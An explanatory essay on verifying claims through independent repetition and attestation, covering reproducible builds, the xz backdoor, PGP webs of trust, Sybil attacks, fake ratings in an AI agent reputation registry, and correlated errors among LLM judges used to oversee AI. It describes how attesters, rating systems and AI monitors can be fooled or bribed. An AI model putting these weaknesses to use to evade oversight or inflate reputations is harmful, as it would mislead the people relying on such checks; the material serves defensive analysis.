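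When a build finishes on a participant's computer, Lila hashes the output, signs that hash together with the recipe's hash using the participant's key, and sends them to a server. If two participants report the same recipe but different outputs, either the build isn't reproducible or someone's machine has a problem. An experimental version has collected more than 150,000 reports, and the Nix community is gradually deploying the system.

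Malka and Engelen acknowledge that Lila still depends on one central server to collect and publish the reports. The server can't forge a signed report, but it could leave reports out or show different ones to different users. Levsen lists transparency logs, which would help users detect this, as future work for Debian's rebuilders.

### The xz backdoor

Agreement among rebuilders proves that a particular binary came from particular source code in a particular build environment, as long as the rebuilders are honest and their tools are sound. It doesn't show that the source is harmless. In the xz attack of 2024, for example, the attacker got malicious code into the source itself.

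Over about three years, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to xz and gained enough trust to publish its releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through ssh, the standard program for logging in to servers. Malka explains that the malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that extracted it during a build was only in the release tarball, an archive of the source that Jia Tan had packed and signed. Many distributions compiled xz from that tarball.

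Rebuilders would not have caught the xz backdoor. They would have started from the same tarball as the official build machine, and because xz builds reproducibly, they would have got the same backdoored library. They would have correctly confirmed that the official build matched the tarball, and a user who required many such confirmations would have installed the package with more confidence than without them.

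Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the XZ backdoor after noticing that ssh had become half a second slower. Reading the code would probably not have revealed it. Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, an audit by a Debian developer, concludes that a careful packager could not reasonably have spotted it. One of the few clues was a version number of 30 in a file where other packages had numbers like 3 or 5.

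Malka proposes compiling xz twice, once from the tarball and once from the public repository. Tarballs often differ from repositories for good reasons, so comparing the sources would raise many false alarms, but the compiled files should still match. When Malka tried this on the backdoored version in NixOS, an operating system based on Nix, the files matched because the backdoor was designed for Debian and Fedora and stayed inactive elsewhere. The two libraries differed, at 258 and 210 kilobytes, only after Malka changed a setting to activate the backdoor. The check works only because Jia Tan left the script that inserted the backdoor out of the repository. Otherwise, both builds would have contained it.

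Debian has also started to check this earlier step. In January 2026 a developer wrote in the mailing-list thread *Include git commit id and git tree id* that about 8% of the source tarballs in unstable could not be proven to match the originals. A service called debaudit now compares Debian's source packages with those of the original projects.

A blog post, *Reproducible Builds* (2024), argues that reproducible builds have no impact on supply-chain security and cost a great deal. The xz attack partly supports this argument, but the SolarWinds attack of 2020 is a counterexample to "no impact". Intruders subverted SolarWinds' build system, and the company signed the altered software with its official keys. A rebuild from clean source would have exposed the change, but customers could not attempt one because SolarWinds did not publish its source.

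### Three conditions for repetition

Rebuilding works as a check on Debian packages because the inputs are public, honest rebuilders get identical results, and each rebuild takes little computing power.

The inputs include everything that affects the result, not only the source code. cen found that the program grep failed to reproduce on one rebuilder, although Arch Linux's own rebuilder had marked it GOOD. The build downloaded translations from the internet, and these had since changed. Inputs also have to stay available. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid app store had once confirmed as reproducible. Reproducible Builds reported that 83% still compiled, and 94% of those were still identical. Missing components caused most of the failures to compile.

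If a rebuild is identical to the original, a computer can confirm it by comparing two hashes. When the two differ, somebody has to decide which differences are harmless. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues wrote rules for deciding this with Python packages, which let them accept 78.9% of the rebuilds that the better tool made from equivalent source. But users also have to trust the rules, since an attacker might hide a change in something the rules ignore. The problem is likely to be worse for AI models, which can give different answers to the same question.

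Volunteers and small companies can take part because rebuilding a package usually takes little computing time. According to Reproducible Builds' *Build network performance stats*, the average test on an ordinary PC processor took just under seven minutes on one day in November 2025, and the project tested several thousand packages a day. Some packages take much longer. Debian lists 13 hours for a version of the Java development kit and three days for the web browser Chromium on a different type of processor. A volunteer can still spare a computer for three days, but could not afford to repeat the training of a large AI model.

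## Webs of trust and fake identities

People who can't repeat a piece of work can rely on a check by someone they trust. PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in the early 1990s, built this practice into software. Anyone can create a key and attach another person's name to it, so PGP users need to know which keys are genuine. Instead of asking a certificate authority, they sign the keys of people whose identity they have checked, and the software uses these signatures to decide which other keys to accept. A clinic might use a similar web of trust to accept a test result from an unfamiliar laboratory because a hospital it knows vouches for it.

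### The acceptance rule

GnuPG, a free version of PGP, stores the keys that a user has collected. The user assigns each key's owner a level of trust: full, marginal or none. According to *A Probabilistic Trust Model for GnuPG*, by Jonczy, Wüthrich and Haenni, the software accepts the user's own key and every key the user has signed. It accepts any other key if one fully trusted person or three marginally trusted people have signed it, provided GnuPG has already accepted the signers' keys. The original PGP required only two marginal signatures. GnuPG also limits a chain of signatures to five steps by default, according to the option descriptions quoted in Sequoia's *Support gpg's `--marginals-needed` option*.

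A more general version of the rule adds the two kinds of signature together. If a key has c signatures from fully trusted people and m from marginally trusted ones, its score under GnuPG's defaults is

L = c + m/3

and the key is valid when L is at least 1.

GnuPG comes with a test that runs the rule on a small graph, and the operating-system project DragonFly BSD hosts a copy. Alice has signed Bobby's key. Bobby has signed the keys of Carol, David and Frank, and each of these three has signed Grace's. The test changes Alice's settings one at a time:

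| Alice's setting | L for Grace's key | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts Bobby fully | 0 | Accepts Carol's, David's and Frank's keys, but not Grace's |
| Also trusts Carol and David marginally | 2/3 | Grace's key is only marginally valid |
| Also trusts Frank marginally | 1 | Accepts Grace's key |
| Limits chains to two steps | none | Grace's key is three steps away and no longer counts |

The rule is quick to compute but can give odd results. Suppose Alice has signed the keys of three people she trusts fully. Each of them has signed the key of a different person she trusts marginally, and those three have all signed Henry's key. GnuPG accepts Henry's key. If the marginally trusted people instead come first in each chain and the fully trusted ones second, each fully trusted person's key has only one marginal signature. GnuPG therefore doesn't accept that key and ignores the signature it made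 on Henry's key. Even with a hundred such chains, GnuPG would not accept Henry's key. Jonczy and colleagues consider this counter-intuitive, since a hundred chains are surely better evidence than three.

### A valid key and a good judge

When Bobby signs Carol's key, he vouches that the key is hers, not that her judgement is good. Carol might check passports carefully or sign anything people send her. Alice has to judge this for herself and enter her rating in GnuPG, which keeps it private. In the test, GnuPG doesn't accept Grace's key until Alice rates Carol, David and Frank herself, even though she already knows their keys are genuine.

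This is why a chain of signatures supports only weak conclusions. Alice can judge Bobby because she knows him, and she may have met Carol. Further along the chain, she has to rate the judgement of strangers, and if she declines to, their signatures count for nothing. In *disjunct paths*, a 2005 thread on GnuPG's mailing list, Gregor Zattler thought it unlikely that an attacker could surround everyone whose key Zattler had signed, but worried that people further along might not know what they were doing when they signed a key. The person who replied agreed that it is easy one step away, but said "you just don't know the people any longer" as the distance grows.

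Jonczy and colleagues proposed replacing the three trust levels with probabilities, which show how much less reliable a chain becomes as it gets longer. In their model, a chain works only if everyone along it is reliable, so the probabilities multiply. A chain of five signatures passes through four other people. If each is 90% reliable, the chain works with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Several separate chains to the same key raise that probability, but only if the people in them fail independently.

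The OpenPGP standard, which PGP and GnuPG both follow, does let users pass on opinions about other people's judgement. With a level 1 trust signature, a user asserts that a key's owner is a reliable introducer of others, and with a level 2 signature, that the owner can be trusted to name such introducers. The acceptance rule that Jonczy and colleagues describe does not use these signatures. If it did, one bad opinion near the start of a chain would affect everything after it.

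For claims about AI, the second kind of judgement is usually the one that matters. The clinic could use a chain of signatures to confirm that a key belongs to a university group that tested Wren, but not to find out whether the group gave Wren enough time on the hacking problems. Somebody would have to vouch for the quality of the group's work, and few people outside the field could do so from their own knowledge.

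### Why the web shrank

PGP users mostly shared their signatures through keyservers, public computers that store keys and exchange copies. Anyone could attach a signature to anyone else's key, and the main network, SKS, would distribute it. In 2019 somebody used this to attack two people who worked on PGP software. *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, one victim's account, reports about 55,000 bogus signatures on a single key, which swelled it to 17 megabytes. The other victim, Robert J. Hansen, received more than twice as much.

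The attack did its damage through the size of the flooded key. It did not fool the acceptance rule, since GnuPG gives no weight to signatures from strangers. GnuPG could usually no longer import the key from the keyservers. On a computer that already had it, checking one signed piece of software took 145 seconds of processor time, when it normally takes much less than one. Hansen warned in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* (2019) that many people who install GnuPG and never update it would sooner or later import a poisoned key, and the program would then appear to have stopped working.

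The SKS servers couldn't easily filter out the junk, because their method of synchronising relies on all of them applying the same filters. The victim recommended a new keyserver that can't be flooded this way. It still distributes key updates and revocation notices, but not signatures by third parties. The web of trust consists of those signatures, so the new keyserver doesn't carry it. People could still exchange signatures directly, but that takes more effort.

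Signing was also rare where it was optional. Before PyPI dropped PGP signatures in 2023, its maintainers looked at about 50,000 signatures uploaded over three years. Stufft (2023), in *Removing PGP from PyPI*, reports that 1,069 keys had made them. About 30% of the keys were not on any major keyserver, and nearly half of the rest failed for other reasons, such as having expired, which left 36% that anyone could meaningfully verify. Even if those keys had made all the signatures, they would have covered only 0.3% of the files. To pass, a key only had to be current and carry information about its owner, and nobody had to have vouched for it.

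### Vouching for contributors

Vouching returned in 2026 as a way to screen contributors to open-source projects. These projects receive proposed changes, called pull requests, from strangers. Writing a plausible change used to take enough effort to discourage most people who didn't understand the code, but AI tools have made it easy. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch (2026) in February to restore a barrier. Each project lists the accounts it has vouched for in a plain text file. It can also denounce an account, optionally giving a reason. The software can automatically close pull requests from anyone the project hasn't vouched for.

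Getting onto the list is meant to be simple. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* quotes Hashimoto's advice that newcomers introduce themselves and explain how they would like to contribute. Only people with special rights in the project can add names. Someone who has been vouched for can't vouch for others, so every chain of vouching within a project is one step long. Being vouched for doesn't give someone the right to change the code, since a reviewer still has to approve each contribution. Willison's *Vouch* notes that each project decides for itself who gets vouched for and how.

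Longer chains appear when projects share lists. Vouch can read another project's file and automatically accept the people that project trusts. The second project then depends on the first one's judgement, including how carefully it reads introductions. In *Show HN*, rosslazer, an independent developer, describes an index that takes this further by gathering the lists from across GitHub and computing a score for each user. Vouches count for more when they come from projects with many stars, GitHub's version of likes. rosslazer's next step is to let projects approve contributors automatically from these scores. But stars come from accounts, so a person with enough fake accounts could make a project look important and then use it to vouch.

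Tangled, a newer code-sharing site, launched its own version in the spring of 2026, which bases the result on the user's own network instead of a project's list. One of its developers wrote in oppi.li's *2026-18* (2026) that this was already useful for spotting trustworthy pull requests. A week later, oppi.li's *2026-19* (2026) described an addition that PGP never had. When a user vouches for or denounces somebody over a pull request, Tangled attaches that pull request as evidence, so people in the user's circle can read the code and decide for themselves instead of guessing whether the voucher has good judgement.

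Both systems handle careless newcomers better than patient attackers. Jia Tan, who put the backdoor in xz, did years of useful work first. Any of these projects would probably have vouched for Jia Tan on the evidence of that work.

### Douceur's result

A web of trust should count people, but it counts signatures. Jonczy and colleagues point out that two marginally trusted users who appear to be different may be one person with two keys, and PGP's rule doesn't account for this. Gaining influence through many fake identities is called a Sybil attack, a term from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which argued that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under assumptions that no large network could meet.

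Douceur considers participants who know each other only through messages. Every message arrives and nobody can jam the network, which favors honest participants. A participant can test whether two names belong to different parties by setting them a task too large for one party, such as solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing or storing a large amount of random data. Douceur then proves four limits on what such tests can achieve.

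If an attacker has 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant, the attacker can pass as 50 participants. Making the test harder doesn't help, because it would shut out the weakest honest participants. The tests also have to take place at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can pass one test under one name, then use the same computer to pass another under a second name, and continue without limit.

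Letting participants vouch for each other makes fake identities even easier to create. If the network admits anyone whom five participants vouch for, five attackers can vouch for as many invented names as they like, and so can one attacker with enough resources to pass as five. Honest participants also have to coordinate their tests. If 100 of them test newcomers whenever it suits them, even a weak attacker can approach them five at a time, using a new name for each group, and get 20 fake identities admitted.

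To limit fake identities, a network without an authority would need participants with nearly equal resources, tests that everyone runs at the same time, and a required number of vouchers greater than the number of dishonest parties in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic at large scale and says fake identities would undermine PGP's chain of vouchers.

However, PGP users can meet in person as well as exchange messages. GnuPG's prompt about how far to trust someone to verify keys lists looking at passports as one method. This works because a government issues passports and tries to give each person only one identity. Douceur notes that systems often rely on such an authority without acknowledging it. For example, a network that treats each internet address as one participant relies on the organisation that allocates addresses, and may fail if the allocation method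 changes.

Many researchers have accepted Douceur's conclusion. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the published papers either recommended certification by a trusted party or offered no solution. It adds that Douceur gives no method for the hard part, which is ensuring that the trusted party issues each participant only one certificate.

### Lists, deposits and proof of personhood

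An admission list avoids the problem by letting someone choose which attesters count. The networks for logs and rebuilding work this way. Browsers accept timestamps only from listed logs, and a user of kpcyrd's installation tool names the rebuilders in advance, so fake rebuilders don't affect that user, however many there are. Whoever writes the list becomes an authority, though a more limited one than a certificate authority, since it chooses the attesters without deciding what they report. Users who know enough can also write their own lists.

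Lists exclude honest strangers too. The browser project Ladybird excluded all strangers in June 2026, when it stopped accepting public pull requests. Its founder, Andreas Kling, explained that effort used to be a reasonable sign of good faith and no longer is (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ladybird now wants only the people who answer for the consequences to change the code.

A network could instead stay open and charge for entry. If each identity costs $100, 100 fake ones cost $10,000. This is Douceur's resource test with money in place of computing power, and it has the same weakness. A hobbyist may not be able to afford $100, while an AI company trying to secure a large contract could buy thousands of identities. A refundable deposit, or stake, is fairer to honest participants because they get it back unless they are found to have misbehaved. But somebody has to decide who misbehaved. That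 might be straightforward if an attester signed two contradictory statements, but much harder if the dispute is over whether a safety test was thorough.

Proof of personhood is meant to show that a distinct human controls a key, preferably without revealing who that person is. The Linux Foundation has been working on this for the Linux kernel, whose developers still use a PGP web of trust. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* traces the effort to October 2024, when the foundation's chief executive, Jim Zemlin, cited the xz attack and asked for a way to protect any open-source project. Developers would prove that they are real people with real relationships, without a central database of identities.

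In the planned system, a project issues a membership credential that a developer can show to other projects. The Linux developer who posts as kernellogger quoted the foundation's aim to have a version ready for kernel maintainers to review on 8 October 2026. One reader asked in reply whether this was the thirty-year-old PGP web of trust again. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026), a talk scheduled for the day before the review, presented the approach as a way to solve the problem while preserving privacy.

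The reader's question is fair, because a credential based on relationships still depends on people vouching honestly. The privacy and the focus on distinct people are new. But the talk's own examples show that proof of personhood can settle little. Besides xz, it mentions the "North Korean developer" problem, in which real people get jobs under false identities. Proof of personhood would limit each of them to one identity, but one identity was enough to publish the backdoored releases of xz.

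It would help even less where the attesters are organisations. Sigsum's three witnesses come from real companies with real staff, but those companies share a parent. If Calder set up three testing firms, each could employ a different person with a valid proof.

### Counting links instead of accounts

Another group of defences relies on the shape of the network. Creating accounts is easy, but persuading an honest person to vouch for one takes some work. An attacker may therefore have a million fake accounts that vouch for each other but only a few links to honest people. SybilLimit, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues published in 2008, uses the scarcity of those links to limit how many fake accounts an honest user will accept.

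When an existing user is deciding whether to accept a newcomer, both send out many random walks, each following links from account to account for a small number of steps. The user's software accepts the newcomer if one of the newcomer's walks ends on the same link as one of the user's. In a well-connected network, a short walk can end almost anywhere, and two honest participants need far fewer walks than there are links to get a match. Shared birthdays are common among a few dozen people for the same reason. With ten million links, a few thousand walks each are enough.

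Walks from the fake accounts mostly stay among the fakes, because few links lead to the honest part of the network. Some do cross over, so SybilLimit also caps how many newcomers can pass by matching any one of the user's walks, which keeps an attacker from using the same match over and over.

SybilLimit caps the number of fake identities accepted for each link between the attacker and an honest member, and this cap grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. In a network of a million honest members, the base-2 logarithm is about 20. If the cap were exactly that, an attacker with ten links could get about 200 fakes accepted, no matter how many they created. The real cap depends on the settings, but doubling the network would barely change it.

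The bound requires honest members to form one well-connected region, where short walks reach almost everywhere. SybilLimit could treat a network of separate communities, such as research groups that seldom work together, as one honest region with several suspicious ones attached, and turn honest people away. The attacker must also have few links compared with the number of honest members, which depends on what counts as a link. If people must meet and check a passport before vouching, links are hard to get. If an introduction in a comment is enough, as Vouch suggests, an attacker could write thousands with an AI model. An attacker could also pay real members to vouch.

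A network for checking AI models would probably have dozens of attesters, not a million. With 30 members the logarithm is about 5, so the same rough estimate allows about 5 fakes per link. An attacker with six links could still get about 30 fakes accepted, as many as there are honest members. But a network that small allows somebody to investigate each attester.

### A reputation registry for AI agents

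AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, increasingly buy services from each other. ERC-8004 is an open standard meant to help an agent decide whether to trust one it has never dealt with. It keeps its records on blockchains, shared public databases that no single party can alter. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every ERC-8004 identity and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch on 29 January 2026 until 13 May.

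The design has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The Reputation Registry holds ratings left by clients. The Validation Registry would record independent checks of an agent's work, such as repeating the work or examining a zero-knowledge proof or an attestation from a trusted execution environment. The Validation Registry is the closest of the three to what Calder's customers need, but nobody had deployed it on the chains in the study.

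By May, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base together had 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the accounts the owner has authorised to run it. The owner can get around this by opening a new account, because the registry cannot link that account to the owner. Reviewers do not have to show that they have dealt with the agent. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings, depending on the chain, had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone the type of payment that agents use.

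The ratings are hard to compare because the standard lets reviewers record any kind of measurement in the same number field. One entry may be a score from 0 to 100, while another is a response time or an agent's revenue in dollars. Even among reviews with the same label, some use a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100.

The standard warns about Sybil attacks and doesn't present the average of all ratings as trustworthy. Anyone requesting a summary must specify which reviewers to include, which in effect requires each user to have an admission list. The standard expects separate services to work out which reviewers are reliable, but Xiong and colleagues found that the services that might supply such a list had yet to emerge.

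### The price of a good score

One way an attacker can move an average is to submit a single extreme rating, if the registry allows it. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. The registry accepts far more extreme values than this, so honest ratings could never accumulate fast enough to protect an agent.

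If users ignore values above some maximum, the attacker needs several ratings at the maximum instead. For an agent with n ratings that average m, the number needed to reach a target t is

k = n × (t − m) / (v − t), rounded up,

where v is the highest rating allowed. Take an agent with ten ratings averaging 80, a target of 90 and a maximum of 100. The formula gives 10 × (90 − 80) / (100 − 90), or ten. Ten ratings of 80 and ten of 100 add up to 1,800, and dividing by 20 gives 90. At Base's median price of $0.0027 per rating, this costs 2.7 cents. An agent with a hundred ratings would need a hundred more, for 27 cents.

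Most agents are easier targets because they have few ratings. The median agent on each chain needed one more rating of 100 to reach 90, so the median cost of manipulation was the price of one rating. Xiong and colleagues compared this cost with the payments that agents on Base had received, counting only payments that could be clearly assigned to one agent. The median was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack.

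They also looked for signs that manipulation had already happened:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

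### Who counts as fake

These shares depend on how the study identifies a Sybil. A new account needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it the first coins. Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer, who first funded that funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers who shared a source, even if the accounts were on different chains. They excluded sources that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but don't mention excluding cryptocurrency exchanges.

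The test could flag honest users. Exchanges commonly send withdrawals to many customers from the same ordinary account, so two strangers who opened their accounts with coins from one exchange would have the same first funder. If one of them then sent coins to a friend, the friend would fall into the same group. The test can also miss attackers, who could fund each fake account from a different source. The true share of fakes could therefore be higher or lower than the reported percentages.

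The behaviour of some groups is stronger evidence of coordination than the funding link alone. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder connects 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all those on the chain. Of these ratings, 73.2% were exactly 70. Twenty unrelated customers of an exchange would be unlikely to do that. On Base, a single operator funded 80 accounts, each of which gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents. All but one of the accounts then became inactive. These accounts are good evidence of manipulation on Base, but they don't help to confirm the figure of 90.6%, because their money came through a smart contract and the main test excludes such funding.

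Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the effect of removing the flagged ratings also differed across the three chains. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings had raised these agents' scores by a median of 11 points, as one would expect if owners were promoting their own agents. On BNB Smart Chain they had lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points, and on Base they had made almost no difference. Some of the flagged accounts may belong to automated rating services that were not meant to deceive anyone. Even so, if one service rates an agent from 20 accounts, those ratings amount to one attester's opinion.

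The evidence for widespread coordination is therefore strong on BNB Smart Chain, at least for the ratings, but less certain for the share of reviewers on Ethereum and Base. Repeating the count without known exchange accounts would show how many of those reviewers still appear coordinated. The finding that manipulation costs little doesn't depend on the funding test.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes, which they have not yet built or tested. One is a standard check for whether an agent is active, so that searches can hide placeholders. Another is a list of permitted labels, each with a fixed unit and range, which would prevent dollars and percentages from being averaged together.

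They would also replace the average with a median or a trimmed mean, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median would defeat a single extreme rating, but it does little against many fake reviewers. If an agent has ten ratings of 80 and an attacker adds ten of 100, the median is 90, the same as the average, and one more fake rating of 100 raises the median to 100.

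Ratings would have to refer to a real payment or task that the registry verifies. At present, reviewers can write anything in the proof-of-payment field. On Base, the study flagged 92.6% of the ratings that declared a payment and the same share of those with no evidence. Verification would stop reviewers from inventing payments, but an owner could still pay their own agent from a second account and lose only the fees.

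Xiong and colleagues suggest that influencing ratings should cost more when more value is at stake. Reviewers might put down a deposit and forfeit it if someone successfully disputes their rating. Alternatively, ratings might count in proportion to the money paid, which would give large customers more say than small ones.

The last proposal is a default Sybil filter that limits the influence of each group of accounts instead of each account. It would also extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every account with the same funding source as the owner. If the filter groups accounts by who funded them, honest customers of a large exchange could have to share one group's limited influence with thousands of strangers, and might be unable to rate an agent whose owner used the same exchange. Xiong and colleagues also allow for grouping by attested identity, which would avoid this but require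 someone to attest the identities.

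## Collusion and shared mistakes among attesters

Even if a network has kept out fake identities, so every attester is a separate, real organisation, counting their confirmations can mislead. Some attesters may be lying, and the honest ones may all have made the same mistake.

### How many liars a vote can survive

Assume for now that honest attesters never make mistakes. Calder says that Wren scored 12% on the hacking test, and n attesters rerun the test. At most f of them are dishonest. The clinic believes the score if at least k attesters confirm it.

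If k were f or less, the dishonest attesters could get a false score accepted on their own, so k has to be greater than f. They could also refuse to confirm a true score, so the honest attesters have to be able to reach k without them, which means that n − f must be at least k. Together these conditions require

n ≥ 2f + 1

Five attesters can tolerate two dishonest ones if three must agree (k = 3). Log witnesses need 3f + 1 members to tolerate f dishonest ones, because a log can show honest witnesses different trees and each will sign the one it sees. Attesters need fewer because honest ones who rerun the same test on the same model can't confirm two different scores. They do have to check that it is the same model, for instance by comparing hashes of the weights.

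### Honest mistakes with a common cause

In practice honest attesters do make mistakes. Suppose there are five, each is wrong about 10% of claims, and the clinic goes with the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when three or more happen to err on the same claim. The probability of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9%. The three terms cover exactly three, four and five wrong attesters. The 10 and the 5 count the ways to pick three or four attesters out of five.

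Now suppose that half of each attester's error comes from a common cause. All five might use the same testing software, with a fault that leads every one of them to the wrong answer on 5% of claims. On the other 95% they err independently, with a probability of about 5.3% each, which keeps each attester's overall error rate at 10%. The majority is then wrong whenever the fault strikes and on about 0.13% of the remaining claims, or 5.1% in all. Adding attesters can't bring this below 5%:

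| Attesters | Majority wrong if mistakes are independent | Majority wrong if half the error is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

A stricter threshold doesn't help either. Five independent attesters would all be wrong about once in 100,000 claims, but attesters with the shared fault would all be wrong at least once in 20.

The clinic could not detect the problem by examining attesters one at a time, because each has the same 10% error rate in both cases. The cases differ only in how often attesters are wrong together. One measure of this is the correlation between two attesters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always fall on the same claims. In the example it is about 0.47.

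Even attesters who use different software can make the same mistake if they share a source or a method. Rebuilders of xz would all have started from the same doctored archive. If five groups follow Calder's instructions and give Wren ten minutes per problem, they will all confirm the 12% figure and all underestimate what a patient attacker could do with the model.

### AI models as checkers

AI models seem to be an inexpensive source of extra attesters. A network could use models from several companies to grade Wren's answers, in the hope that the models would make different mistakes.

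Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions to test whether different models make different mistakes. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

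A grader tends to overrate models that share its mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, it gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because an answer counted as right whenever both models had made the same error. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge free-form answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher, 51% against 41%, on the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

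Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. For m judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the standard formula is

m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that above about 2.6 (1/0.391). The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best single member on 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

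The test counted whatever most of 100 people had chosen as the right answer, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "mistakes" are debatable. But this can't explain most of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a different task with fixed answers. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. That estimate is probably too high, because the simulation drew each person's answer independently.

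Newer models share mistakes too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%, though with so few such problems the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. No vote could have produced the right answer to those 17, since no model had proposed it. Chen also showed that the correlation between pairs of models isn't enough to predict how often a whole panel fails, as estimates based on it were only 2.1–2.3%. Some of the 17 may instead be errors in the answer key, which would also make all 67 models appear wrong.

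Choosing judges from different companies is the obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the closest. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may achieve little. If two checkers accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, they both accept the same false claim with probability

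p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong 1% plus r times 9% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, estimating their judgements from their internal activity, and found that r was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the 10% example, that difference would reduce joint failures only from 4.2% to 3.3%. The measured joint failure rates were 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method of reading the internal activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family, failing together 8.9% of the time compared with 8.4%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a network would do better to measure particular pairs than to choose them by company.

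Measuring shared mistakes usually requires knowing the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this. They give each checker a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two checkers accept both statements, they must have made a mistake together. In the models' written answers, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors. It misses cases where both checkers accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

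### Bribing a majority

Some networks pay attesters for agreeing with the majority. SchellingCoin, a proposed way to bring facts about the world onto a blockchain, relies on such payments. Anyone who expects the others to be truthful has a reason to be truthful too. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that could take over such a network at no cost to the attacker.

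Suppose the network pays $100 to each attester who ends up in the majority and nothing to the others. Wren's true score is 40%, so honest attesters would reject Calder's figure of 12%. Calder then makes a binding promise that if the majority rejects the 12%, it will pay $101 to everyone who confirmed it. An attester now faces these payments:

| | Attester rejects the 12% | Attester confirms the 12% |
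|---|---|---|
| Most others reject it | $100 | $101, from Calder |
| Most others confirm it | $0 | $100 |

Confirming pays more in both rows, so attesters have a reason to confirm even if they expect the attack to fail. (An attester whose vote breaks a tie gets $100 either way.) If everyone reasons like this, everyone confirms the false score, and Calder owes nothing, because it promised to pay only if the attack failed. The name comes from the size of the bribe, which is the normal reward, P, plus a small extra amount, epsilon.

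Deposits make the attack harder but don't prevent it. If attesters in the minority also lose a $10,000 deposit, Calder has to promise each of them slightly more than $10,100. With five attesters, at most two can confirm the figure and still be in the minority, so Calder would have to show that it has about $20,200. Most AI companies could do that easily, and Calder keeps the money if the bribe works.

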